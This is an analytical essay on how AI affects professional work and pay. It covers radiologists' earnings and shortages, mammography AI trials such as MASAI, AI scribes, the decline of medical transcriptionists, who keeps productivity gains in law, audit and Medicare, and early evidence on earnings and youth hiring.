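Radiologists earned an average of $571,000, 9 per cent more than the year before, in a Medscape survey that included about 177 of them, according to Stempniak in *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. Doctors as a whole gained about 3 per cent that year, AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth* reports. A much larger Doximity survey, covered in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*, found a 6.6 per cent rise for radiologists. Radiologists earned $350,000 in Medscape's first report in 2011, according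 to Radiology Business' *Radiology rises to the No. 3 highest paid specialty, surpassing cardiology*. Consumer prices have risen by nearly half since then, so radiologists' pay has risen by only about a tenth after inflation.

### Reading scans is only part of the job

Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) timed radiologists at three hospitals in Vancouver and found that they spent only about 36 per cent of their working day interpreting images. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when AI speeds up the reading, doctors spend more time on their other work.

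That share is small enough to explain why the occupation survives, but not why it is growing. If AI did all the reading and nobody had to check it, a hospital with the same number of patients would need 36 per cent fewer radiologist hours. The explanation also doesn't fit radiologists who spend most of their time reading. Jeff Chang, who co-founded the software company Rad AI, spent a decade reading 150 to 200 studies a night shift, which left little time for advising anyone. Jobs like that should have been the first to go. Yet a healthcare consultant quoted by Stempniak cited the amount of remote radiology work, most of which is reading, in explaining why pay is so high.

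### More scans

Demand for imaging has grown much faster than the number of people who interpret it. A study of 46.4 million examinations at 167 American practices, cited by the pay-comparison company Marit Health, found that volume rose 31 per cent between early 2018 and early 2024. If the number of radiologists kept growing by about 1 per cent a year, as it did up to 2022, each had about 23 per cent more examinations to read by early 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads had risen 25 per cent by early 2025. Radiologists therefore absorbed most of the growth by reading more scans each.

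Most of the reasons for the growth are unrelated to AI. According to Issue Number One, a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, older people use imaging at least twice as much as everyone else, and the baby boomers are now past 65. Emergency doctors order scans because it is quicker than a full examination and because a missed diagnosis can lead to a lawsuit. The Affordable Care Act also extended health insurance to more people.

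The Jevons argument needs people to buy more because the price fell, but AI has given patients no obvious price cut on reading a scan, and most estimates suggest that demand for medical care responds weakly to price anyway. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives AI some of the credit for making imaging cheaper and faster, but doesn't estimate how much. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), which reproduces a CNN report, describes one way this could happen. In it, René Vidal, an engineering and radiology professor at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that AI can produce a good MRI image from fewer measurements, so a hospital can scan more patients in a day. In that case, AI speeds up the scanner and creates more work for the person who reads the scans.

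### Training places

Radiologists train through a residency, a period of supervised hospital work that takes five or six years in this specialty. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays for most American residency places, and in 1997 Congress capped the number it funds. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes training places as relatively flat over the past 30 years. Malhotra and colleagues, using records from the system that matches graduates to hospitals, found that radiology places rose by 33 per cent between 2010 and 2025, to 1,449. Their count is more reliable, so supply is tight but has grown. Since 2002 radiology places have increased by 66 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for all specialties.

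Between 2010 and 2022, at least 1,000 people started training in radiology each year, but the profession grew by only about 340 a year, so roughly two-thirds of the new radiologists replaced others who left. Medicare recently began to add 200 training places a year across all specialties, but radiology received only 16.9 in the first two years, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

Headcount is also a weaker test of Hinton's advice because radiologists take years to train. A medical graduate who followed the advice in 2016 by choosing another specialty would otherwise have finished a radiology residency around 2022, the year Malhotra's count ends. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that such forecasts could still worsen the shortage by putting students off.

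A limit on entry explains rising pay better than it explains rising headcount. When demand grows and few people can qualify, hospitals bid against each other for staff. Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage* reports projections from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies the economics of imaging. If the number of training places stays the same, there will be 25.7 per cent more radiologists in 2055 than in 2023. Imaging will grow by 16.9 to 26.9 per cent over the same period if each person's use stays the same. The institute therefore expects the shortage to last, but its forecast extends current use and staffing, so it does not account for software that changes either.

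### The physician's signature

Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician performs the final read. It is also unclear who would be liable if software missed a cancer. The payment rule is the strictest kind of sign-off requirement, but it does not set how long the physician must spend on each scan. If AI halved reading time, a hospital could employ half as many readers and still comply.

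The rule also makes no difference until a tool can read scans alone, and American regulators have not let radiology software do so. Of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by early 2026, 1,041 were for radiology, and they work alongside a doctor. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the software company Harrison.ai to exempt some detection and triage software from review before sale, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists uneven performance and false results among the agency's concerns.

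Software that drafts the radiologist's report is closer to the market. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers an Aidoc tool that writes preliminary text for chest X-rays, and Harrison.ai announced the same status in November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit a sale. Two radiologists' organisations, the American College of Radiology and the RSNA, have opposed going further. Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that they once asked the FDA not to develop a route to approval for autonomous tools. They argued that the software was not close to safe enough, though their members would also lose work to it.

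In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received the first European certificate for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, although about 97 per cent show nothing wrong. Vara's software closes the cases it classifies as clearly normal and sends all others to at least one radiologist. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, so a second system monitors cancer detection, recall rates and changes in equipment at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if the figures drift.

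The certificate covers only organised screening, not patients who already have symptoms. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that the company's headline study tested a different way of using the software. Vara funded that study, which included more than 460,000 women and compared ordinary double reading with AI-supported double reading, according to MedTech Dive. It found more cancers with AI, which is encouraging, but it didn't test the software reading scans without a human reader. Vara expects no immediate adoption because national guidelines have to change first.

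Adoption could cut the work sharply. A programme that reads 100 mammograms twice does 200 readings. If the software closed 60 of the cases and two radiologists read the other 40, 80 readings would remain. In the United States the first effect might be on pay. The breast radiologist Wendie Berg suggested in October 2026 that autonomous AI could bring "dramatic shifts in compensation", according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026). Many employers now pay breast radiologists mainly by relative value units, points that Medicare assigns to each service and has begun to trim on the assumption that doctors get faster. Normal mammograms are quick to read, so a radiologist who no longer read them would lose the easiest points and keep the slow cases.

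### Trials in breast screening

The best evidence on AI that replaces some of radiologists' reading comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

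*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) presents them alongside the trial's earlier reports.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
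| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2 per cent with AI. The main test was the rate of cancers that appear between screenings, because these show what the readers missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if it could not plausibly raise that rate by 20 per cent or more. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore shows that AI was not much worse on this measure, but not whether it was better. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers found with AI would never have caused harm.

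The source of the saving matters for jobs. The workload figure counts readings, and it fell mostly because the second reader was dropped, not necessarily because each reading became quicker. *ESR Essentials* describes an experiment in which radiologists who read mammograms with AI became more accurate but took 149 seconds a case, compared with 146 without it. Assistance alone saved no time there, whereas in MASAI one of the two doctors had a task removed.

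Researchers have also used AI as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI read each mammogram in addition to two radiologists and could send a case to their joint review even when both had cleared it. The three readers together did better than the usual two, but the arrangement does not reduce radiologists' work.

Headcount could fall in breast cancer screening. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 at regular intervals, so cheaper reading does not bring in more women, and only a policy change can add work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which describes the German programme, reports that recent guidelines recommend also screening women in their forties and early seventies. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI, but they are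 short of breast radiologists, so the first effect will probably be fewer vacancies.

### Doctors who use AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested the more common arrangement, in which a radiologist sees the AI's opinion and then decides. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, they had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with the AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but on average the predictions did not, even though the AI was accurate. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment, and treated them as independent evidence although both were based on the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist or to the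 AI than to both.

Other experiments found the opposite mistake. In studies that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In one randomised trial, doctors working through written cases scored 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. Written cases leave out the work of getting the facts from a patient. Still, if a doctor using a model does worse than the model alone, the reason for keeping the doctor has to be something other than accuracy at that task.

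There is also some evidence that doctors lose skills they stop using. In one study, after AI became routine in colonoscopy, doctors working without it found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 22.4 per cent of procedures, down from 28.4 per cent. The study compared periods before and after AI was introduced, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

### Less time saved than promised

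Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because somebody has to decide which flagged findings are real. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One that he makes more decisions every day because of the software. Only about 30 per cent of American radiologists used AI in their routine work in 2025. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 46 per cent said its accuracy met their expectations.

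Drafting tools look more promising. Chang says that Rad AI's software, which writes report conclusions, saves close to an hour a shift, though he has a commercial interest in the product. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new practices built around AI that make similar efficiency claims. The better figure comes from *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 24,000 X-rays at an American hospital group. Radiologists who started from an AI draft finished 15.5 per cent faster.

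If that saving applied to all reading, and reading takes 36 per cent of the day, it would free about 5.6 per cent of a radiologist's time. Imaging volume grew by about 4.6 per cent a year in the study of 167 practices, so one such tool would offset a little over a year's growth in scans. That would be useful to a hospital but too small to shrink the profession.

### What a shortage hides

These explanations are hard to separate because American hospitals want more radiologists than they can find. HealthManagement (2025) estimates that about 37,500 are practising and that the shortfall is about 1,500. A recruitment site's analysis, cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, found 1,470 radiology jobs that had been open for more than 60 days in May 2026, so the shortfall estimate looks reasonable. During such a shortage, headcount depends on how many people have qualified, and a tool that saves labour would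 reduce vacancies before it reduced jobs.

On these figures, a 4 per cent productivity gain would close the staffing gap, since 39,000 divided by 37,500 is 1.04. Growth in scan volumes would reopen the gap within a year, and productivity would have to rise faster than scan volumes for several years before hospitals employed fewer radiologists. Headcount would have held up even if the remaining tasks had not gained value and clients had not responded to price.

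Radiology refutes the forecast that an occupation will empty within ten years of AI matching its experts at their best-known task. Radiologists' rising pay is weaker evidence for Autor's claim that automation makes the remaining tasks worth more, because a shortage of radiologists alone would raise pay. Radiology may also be a poor guide to most other occupations, which do not limit entry or legally require a practitioner's signature. Breast screening in Sweden could provide a cleaner test, because some regions adopted AI before others and researchers could compare how many breast radiologists each region employs.

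### AI note-taking

Doctors in every specialty write notes, and software now does much of the drafting. An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts a note for the doctor to correct. Writing notes is not the expert core of the job, so the expertise model predicts that doctors should gain from automating part of it.

Lukac and colleagues (2025) ran one of the first randomised trials of AI scribes, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, at the University of California, Los Angeles. They assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two products or to neither for two months. Doctors given Nabla spent 9.5 per cent less time writing notes than the group without a scribe. Those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7 per cent less, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Both groups used their scribe in about a third of visits. If Nabla's whole effect came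 from those visits, it cut the time for each of those notes by roughly a third.

Afshar and colleagues (2025) found a larger time saving in a trial at the University of Wisconsin, where they gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe in stages over 24 weeks. The clinicians spent about half an hour less on notes each day and reported less exhaustion.

Little of the saved time seems to have gone to extra patients. Rotenstein and colleagues (2026) followed more than 8,000 clinicians at five American academic medical centres, about 1,800 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters spent about 16 minutes less on notes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, and saw about half a patient more each week. A doctor with five full clinic days would save 80 minutes a week, and half an appointment would take perhaps 15 minutes. The rest may have gone to other paperwork, more attention to each patient or finishing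 work earlier. Clinicians chose whether to adopt, so adopters may differ from non-adopters.

In a group of 100 doctors, an extra half visit per doctor each week adds up to 50 visits, close to the workload of one more doctor. Unless clinics start filling the saved time with appointments, scribes will affect doctors' working lives far more than the number of doctors.

### Medical transcriptionists

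Before speech recognition, many doctors dictated their notes and medical transcriptionists typed them up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted these workers for its occupational handbook and published a ten-year forecast with each count.

| Year | Medical transcriptionists | Forecast for the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 105,200 | +11% |
| 2010 | 95,100 | +6% |
| 2012 | 84,100 | +8% |
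| 2014 | 70,000 | −3% |
| 2016 | 57,400 | −3% |
| 2018 | 58,000 | −3% |

The number of medical transcriptionists fell by 45 per cent in ten years, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected it to rise by 11 per cent. Over the same period the number of physicians and surgeons rose from about 661,000 to about 757,000. The decline came before AI scribes. Speech recognition turned dictation directly into text, electronic records gave doctors templates to fill in, and hospitals sent some of the remaining typing to cheaper workers abroad. Automation therefore accounts for only part of the loss, and the figures don't show how much.

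In 2008 the Bureau reasoned that an older population would need more tests and treatment, which would mean more notes to transcribe. The population did need more tests and treatment, which kept radiologists busy, but this did not help transcriptionists because software could do nearly all of their main task. Those who stayed mostly corrected text that software had produced, which takes fewer people.

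However, some of the typing moved to doctors, who earn far more than transcriptionists and began to enter or correct their own notes. Part of the time that AI scribes now save doctors is time they began spending on notes when hospitals stopped paying someone else to type them.

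## Who keeps the gain from faster work

The minutes an AI scribe saves can benefit the doctor, the patient or the hospital, which may add an appointment and collect the fee. Whenever a tool speeds up paid work, how the people involved divide the gain affects pay and headcount.

Professionals may well keep much of the gain. Clients who need an audit opinion or a diagnosis must go to someone with a licence. That person knows the client's affairs and is liable if the work is wrong, a risk most software companies avoid. The tool is also cheap. Suppose an accountant who works alone charges $150 an hour and pays $1,200 a year for software that saves three hours a week. Over 46 working weeks those hours are worth $20,700, so the software company receives about 6 per cent of the gain and the accountant keeps the rest.

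Accountants who work faster can earn more if they sell the saved hours at the old price, but other groups can take part of the gain. Clients can ask for a lower fee or take their work to a rival. In a larger firm the owners set salaries, so an employed accountant may see none of the gain. Insurers and governments, which pay for most medical care, can cut what they pay for each service. Software companies can raise their prices once a firm depends on the tool.

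### Pay and headcount when professionals compete

The demand formula holds pay fixed, so it can't be used to work out how much of the gain professionals keep. An extension lets pay adjust until the number of people willing to do the work matches the number that clients need. As before, clients buy a quantity p^(−ε). At pay w, the number of professionals, L, is w^η, where η is the supply elasticity, the percentage by which their number rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. Firms compete until they make no profit, so each professional earns the value of what they produce, w = p × A. Price, pay and headcount all start at 1, and the tool is free.

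Clients have to buy everything the professionals produce, so p^(−ε) = A × w^η. Substituting w/A for p and solving for w gives

w = A^((ε − 1)/(ε + η))

Headcount equals this factor raised to the power η. The table uses the tool from the earlier examples, which cuts hours by 30 per cent, so A is 1.43.

| Demand elasticity, ε | Supply elasticity, η | Pay | Headcount | Price to clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
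| 1.5 | 0.5 | +9% | +5% | −23% |
| 1.5 | 4 | +3% | +14% | −28% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −16% | −9% | −41% |
| 0.5 | 4 | −4% | −15% | −33% |

Competing professionals gain only if the price elasticity of demand (ε) is above 1, and clients get most of the benefit unless ε is much higher. Measured in logarithms, so that the two groups' shares add up to the whole gain, professionals keep (ε − 1)/(ε + η), where η is the elasticity of labor supply. They keep a quarter if ε is 1.5 and η is 0.5. With the same η, they would need an ε of 2.5 to keep half, which is far above most estimates for medical care.

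The elasticity of labour supply determines whether a gain arrives mainly as higher pay or as more jobs. It is low where training is long or places are limited, as in radiology, and high where outsiders can qualify quickly. It also tends to grow with time, because people need years to respond to higher pay. In a profession with elastic demand, pay might therefore be 9 per cent higher at first, with few newcomers, but only 3 per cent higher ten years later, with many more members.

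When demand is inelastic, the price of professional work falls by a larger percentage than the time saved. With both elasticities at 0.5, a tool that saves 30 per cent of the time lowers the price by 41 per cent. Clients do not want enough extra work to keep everyone busy, and few professionals leave, so those who stay accept lower fees.

The accountant who works alone calculated the gain correctly, but the result holds only for early users. The first accountant to buy the software sells the saved hours at fees still based on the slower way of working. Once most accountants have it, fees fall, because a licence protects accountants from software companies and unlicensed competitors but they still compete with each other.

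### Billing and market power

The way clients pay affects how quickly they share in the gain. Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours at $600 an hour, and a tool cuts the time to seven. A firm that bills by the hour and keeps the same rate now charges $4,200 instead of $6,000, so the client receives the whole gain without asking. A firm that quoted a fixed fee of $6,000 still collects the full amount, so it keeps the gain.

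| Payment method | Who gains first | What can move the gain later |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate | Client | The firm raises its rate |
| Fixed fee for each job | Firm | Clients negotiate, or a rival charges less |
| Fee set by an insurer or government | Doctor or hospital | The payer cuts the fee |
| Salary | Employer | The employee wins a raise or changes jobs |

A firm that bills by the hour has little reason to adopt the tool, because its revenue from each job falls by 30 per cent. Across the profession, however, hourly billing at unchanged rates keeps headcount highest when demand is elastic, because lower bills bring in more clients. A single firm can't count on getting those clients, so it has good reason to raise its rate instead.

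Firms with market power can keep prices up without losing much work to rivals. They may have this power because clients cannot judge what a job should cost, because changing lawyers in the middle of a dispute is expensive, or because only a few firms can handle the largest cases. If such firms keep the price of each case unchanged, they need 30 per cent fewer professionals, as in the earlier example of the fixed-fee will. If η is 4, pay also falls by about 9 per cent, because more people want the work than there are jobs. The firms' wage bill drops by 36 per cent and the owners keep the saving.

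If ε were 1.5, competition would have raised headcount by 14 per cent and pay by 3 per cent with the same tool and clients. Keeping prices up therefore protects the owners' income but leaves fewer jobs than competition would. Many of the owners are professionals, so much of the gain may stay inside the profession but go to its senior members.

Firms that keep the gain instead of cutting prices reduce employment less where clients would not have bought more at lower prices, as with statutory audits. In the model, competition would also hurt auditors most, so they have the strongest reason to resist it.

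### Law firm rates and profits

American law firms have so far raised their prices while buying AI. *2026 State of the U.S. Legal Market*, a summary of an annual report by the Thomson Reuters Institute and Georgetown Law, gives the changes for 2025.

| Measure | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Demand for legal work | Up nearly 2% |
| Hourly rates | Up more than 7% |
| Lawyers' pay | Up more than 8% |
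| Technology spending | Up nearly 10% |
| Average profit | Up about 13% |

Law firms still billed nearly 90 per cent of their revenue by time. With demand measured in hours, higher rates account for more than three-quarters of the growth in fees. Owners, employed lawyers and software companies all did well, and owners' income grew fastest.

It is much less clear that AI produced the profits. If the tools had removed a large share of the hours from each matter, total hours should have fallen unless clients brought many more matters, but total hours rose. The report attributes the extra demand to changes in regulation and to political instability, which create legal work whether or not lawyers use AI. Thomson Reuters' *The $2,000 hour problem* describes clients watching the benefits of AI go entirely to firms' profits, but the company sells AI tools to lawyers and has an interest in persuading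 both firms and clients that the benefits are large.

Hourly rates are also a poor guide to what clients pay for a piece of work. According to Thomson Reuters, standard rates at the 100 highest-earning American firms passed $1,000 an hour for the first time in 2025, and some lawyers charge $2,000. The company suggests that work that once took ten hours could in theory take one. If so, a firm could double its rate from $1,000 to $2,000 and the client's bill would still fall from $10,000 to $2,000, giving the client most of the gain.

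In Above the Law's *Less Hours Worked & Fewer Lawyers Needed*, Stephen Embry, a lawyer who blogs about legal technology, calculates what a firm would have to charge to keep the whole gain from faster work. A brief that takes 25 hours at $300 an hour costs $7,500. If AI cuts the time to 10 hours, the firm has to charge $750 an hour to collect the same fee. Embry doubts that clients would accept that rate. He also doubts that the remaining hours are worth more, since a partner should already have been spending those ten hours on strategy.

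A smaller saving would be easier to offset with higher rates. To keep all the gain from a 30 per cent saving in hours, a firm has to raise its hourly rate by 43 per cent, which takes a little over five years at 7 per cent a year. It could therefore keep the gain without announcing an unusual increase, provided its rates would otherwise have stayed level.

Thomson Reuters reports that more than 80 per cent of senior corporate lawyers do not yet require their outside firms to use AI. Clients have instead cut costs by moving work from firms that charge over $1,000 an hour to smaller ones that average about $600. If the work takes the same number of hours, that saves roughly 40 per cent without new technology. Demand at midsize firms grew by nearly 5 per cent in late 2025, while the largest firms struggled to reach 2 per cent. This shift can lower the average rate clients pay even if every firm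 raises its own. Within five years, 52 per cent of corporate lawyers plan to handle more work themselves, which would limit what outside firms can charge.

### Fee pressure in audit

*KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (Irish Times, 2026), reprinted from the Financial Times, reports that KPMG International, which coordinates KPMG's national accounting firms, told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to share its savings from AI. KPMG threatened to find another auditor if Grant Thornton refused a significant fee cut. The fee fell 14 per cent, from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for the 2025 audit.

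The 14 per cent probably overstates what AI saved, because KPMG also argued that its accounts were not especially complicated and that Grant Thornton knew them well after several years. Few clients know as much about the cost of an audit as KPMG does, so most would find it harder to make the same case. KPMG told the Financial Times that developing and operating AI systems can add costs and that the most likely benefit in auditing was better quality, an argument it may also make to its own audit clients.

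Audit fees are still generally rising. The data company Ideagen Audit Analytics found that average fees rose in all but one of the European countries it surveyed. This is compatible with the earlier finding that American firms which invested more in AI charged about 2 per cent less after three years. That study compared firms with each other, so fees could have been rising at all of them.

### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

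Medicare can cut a price without negotiating. It pays doctors a dollar rate for each relative value unit, or point, assigned to a service. From January 2026 it reduced the points for the doctor's own work by 2.5 per cent on about 7,700 services, including procedures, scans and diagnostic tests. Franco and Crossan (2025), in *CMS Releases CY 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule*, explain that this "efficiency adjustment" excludes services paid by time, such as many office visits and mental health care. A radiologist whom Medicare pays by the scan keeps the gain from faster reading until the fee changes, but a therapist paid by time has no similar gain because an hour of therapy still takes an hour.

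The agency that runs Medicare set the cut by adding up five years of the productivity adjustment in its index of doctors' costs. That adjustment is based on productivity in the whole economy, and the agency did not measure how much faster doctors had become. Newer data would have produced a cut of 3.6 per cent, but the agency chose a smaller one and will recalculate in 2029. According to HealthLeaders, it also cited research that the times it had assumed for many services were too long, so part of the cut may correct old errors. The American Medical Association's *What to expect from the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* objects that the decision did not rest on new data. The objection has force, because doctors lose the same amount whether or not they have a tool that saves them time.

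Medicare didn't keep the money either, so taxpayers gained almost nothing. Changes to the points must leave its total spending on doctors roughly unchanged. The agency therefore raised the dollar rate for all services by 0.49 per cent, partly to give back what the adjustment saved. The cut moved income from doctors who perform procedures and read scans to doctors who spend their time talking to patients.

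Doctors barely felt the efficiency adjustment in 2026 because Congress had raised Medicare's rates by 2.5 per cent for that year only. Medicare paid most doctors $32.35 a point in 2025 and $33.40 in 2026. After the adjustment, work that had earned $32.35 earned about $32.57. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) reports that payment rates will fall by an average of 2.31 per cent for most physicians in 2027, mainly because the temporary increase expires. Unless Congress adds money, the same work would then earn about $31.80, nearly 2 per cent less than in 2025 before allowing for inflation.

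Medicare also changes prices for reasons unrelated to technology. From 2027, CMS, the agency that runs the programme, will pay 20 per cent less for the cheaper service when a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, because it thinks the two payments cover some of the same work. Law firms' clients have no comparable way to change thousands of prices at once.

### Pay in Denmark after chatbots

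The best evidence on whether the gain reaches employees' pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official earnings records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including accountants and legal professionals. They compared the change in earnings after ChatGPT's release between workers who used AI chatbots and similar workers who did not.

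Users reported that chatbots saved them an average of 2.8 per cent of their working hours. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3 to 7 per cent of the productivity gain reached workers as higher earnings. They found average earnings effects close to zero and could rule out a change of more than 1 per cent. For someone on $80,000 a year, a 2.8 per cent gain is worth $2,240, of which the worker would receive roughly $70 to $160.

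In the small competitive model, each professional earns the value of what they produce, so someone who gets 2.8 per cent more done with a tool should earn 2.8 per cent more than a colleague who doesn't use it. The Danish figures are inconsistent with this prediction. Employers pay for a job and adjust salaries slowly, and they may not know who saves time. Comparing users with non-users can't show whether a tool raises or lowers pay for a whole occupation, because such a change would affect both groups.

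In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) extended the earnings records to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. They again found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average changes larger than 2 per cent. This held for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large productivity gains. Employment and total wages changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

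Eighty-five per cent of users said they spent the saved time on other work tasks. If that work was useful, the benefit went to employers or clients, although these earnings data can't confirm it. Some of the time went to new tasks the chatbots created, such as checking their output.

People who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. There were too few of them to affect the average. They had also usually moved to better-paid occupations, and people often change jobs because somebody offers them more money, so chatbots may explain only a little of the difference. Still, the finding is consistent with how salaries work, since an employee who becomes more productive may have to move to a new employer or occupation to be paid for it.

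### Lower wage growth in exposed occupations

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, suggests that employers have gained by holding down pay. It covers 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025 and uses Anthropic's records to measure how far people in each occupation use Claude for their tasks. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower in the most exposed occupations than in the rest, with no detectable change in employment.

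Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7 per cent of a salary of roughly $72,000, so they apparently mean that pay is 6.7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

The pattern of losses gives reason for doubt. The estimated decline is 24.3 per cent for service workers and 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect for top earners. A 24 per cent loss is hard to attribute to a tool that saves the average Danish user less than 3 per cent of working time. Low-paid Americans also received unusually large raises after the pandemic, and those raises then slowed, so some of the decline attributed to AI could be due to that slowdown. Apollo is not a disinterested source, because it invests in companies whose value depends partly on whether they keep the gains from AI.

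*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports the opposite result for pay. After ChatGPT's release, earnings rose in the American occupations more exposed to language models, with little or no change in unemployment. The two studies measure exposure differently and cover different periods, and neither has data on which employers adopted the tools. Even Edlich and Slok's results give no clear sign of lower pay for lawyers, accountants and doctors, most of whom are well paid.

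### Established workers and newcomers

A change in average pay can also hide a transfer from people already in an occupation to people joining it. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) compared the text of breakthrough patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. They classed a technology as labour-saving if it resembled an occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting if it resembled the non-routine ones. A system for estimating construction costs, for example, counts as augmenting architects' work. They then followed workers' earnings in American administrative records from 1981 to 2016.

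The table gives the change associated with moving from the median level of exposure to a level that only a tenth of cases exceed.

| Outcome | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Earnings of people already in it, over five years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1.0% to −1.7% |
| Earnings of newcomers, relative to similar established workers | No clear effect | +2.4% to +4.1% |

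Labour-augmenting technology raised total pay mainly because employers hired more people. Existing workers earned slightly less than they otherwise would have. Kogan and colleagues attribute this to skills specific to one generation of technology, which lose value when the next one arrives.

The pattern of losses supports the explanation. Older workers had losses, but those aged 25 to 35 did not. Workers in the bottom half of the pay range for their job were almost unaffected, while the best-paid 5 per cent lost 4.6 per cent. The losses were concentrated in white-collar work. An experienced accountant may therefore have both the firmest hold on clients and the most to lose when methods change. Occupations that depend on dealing with people showed almost no effect from either kind of technology, which is more encouraging for professionals who spend much of their time advising clients.

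Kogan and colleagues also have a model in which pay rises less if workers can enter easily. A tool raises pay for a task in the model if lower prices increase demand for the task more strongly than cheaper technology leads firms to replace labour. An ε above 1 may therefore not be enough to raise pay where firms can easily replace people with the tool.

The result for newcomers is less certain than the one for established workers, because it rests on a small group and because people who choose to enter a changing occupation may be unusually well suited to it. The estimates in the table also leave out gains that spread through an industry. When Kogan and colleagues measured these separately, they found that new technology raised the earnings of workers in the same industry whose tasks it did not affect.

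Studies that follow individual workers largely miss owners. Kogan and colleagues used the wages that American employers report to the tax authorities, and Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish records of employees. Many partners in law and accounting firms take a share of the profits instead of a wage, and many doctors own their practices. The 13 per cent rise in American law firms' profits is mostly partners' income.

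## Hiring since generative AI

Earnings records don't include the people a firm decides not to hire. Those decisions show up only as slower growth in headcount, usually among young workers. Economists have looked for this slowdown in payroll records, company surveys and job adverts. Most agree that young people are finding it harder to get into jobs where AI is useful, but they disagree about how much of the difficulty AI has caused.

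### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known study uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI and followed employment in each group month by month. In the most exposed occupations, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6 per cent between late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and September 2025, while the number of older workers rose by 6 to 9 per cent.

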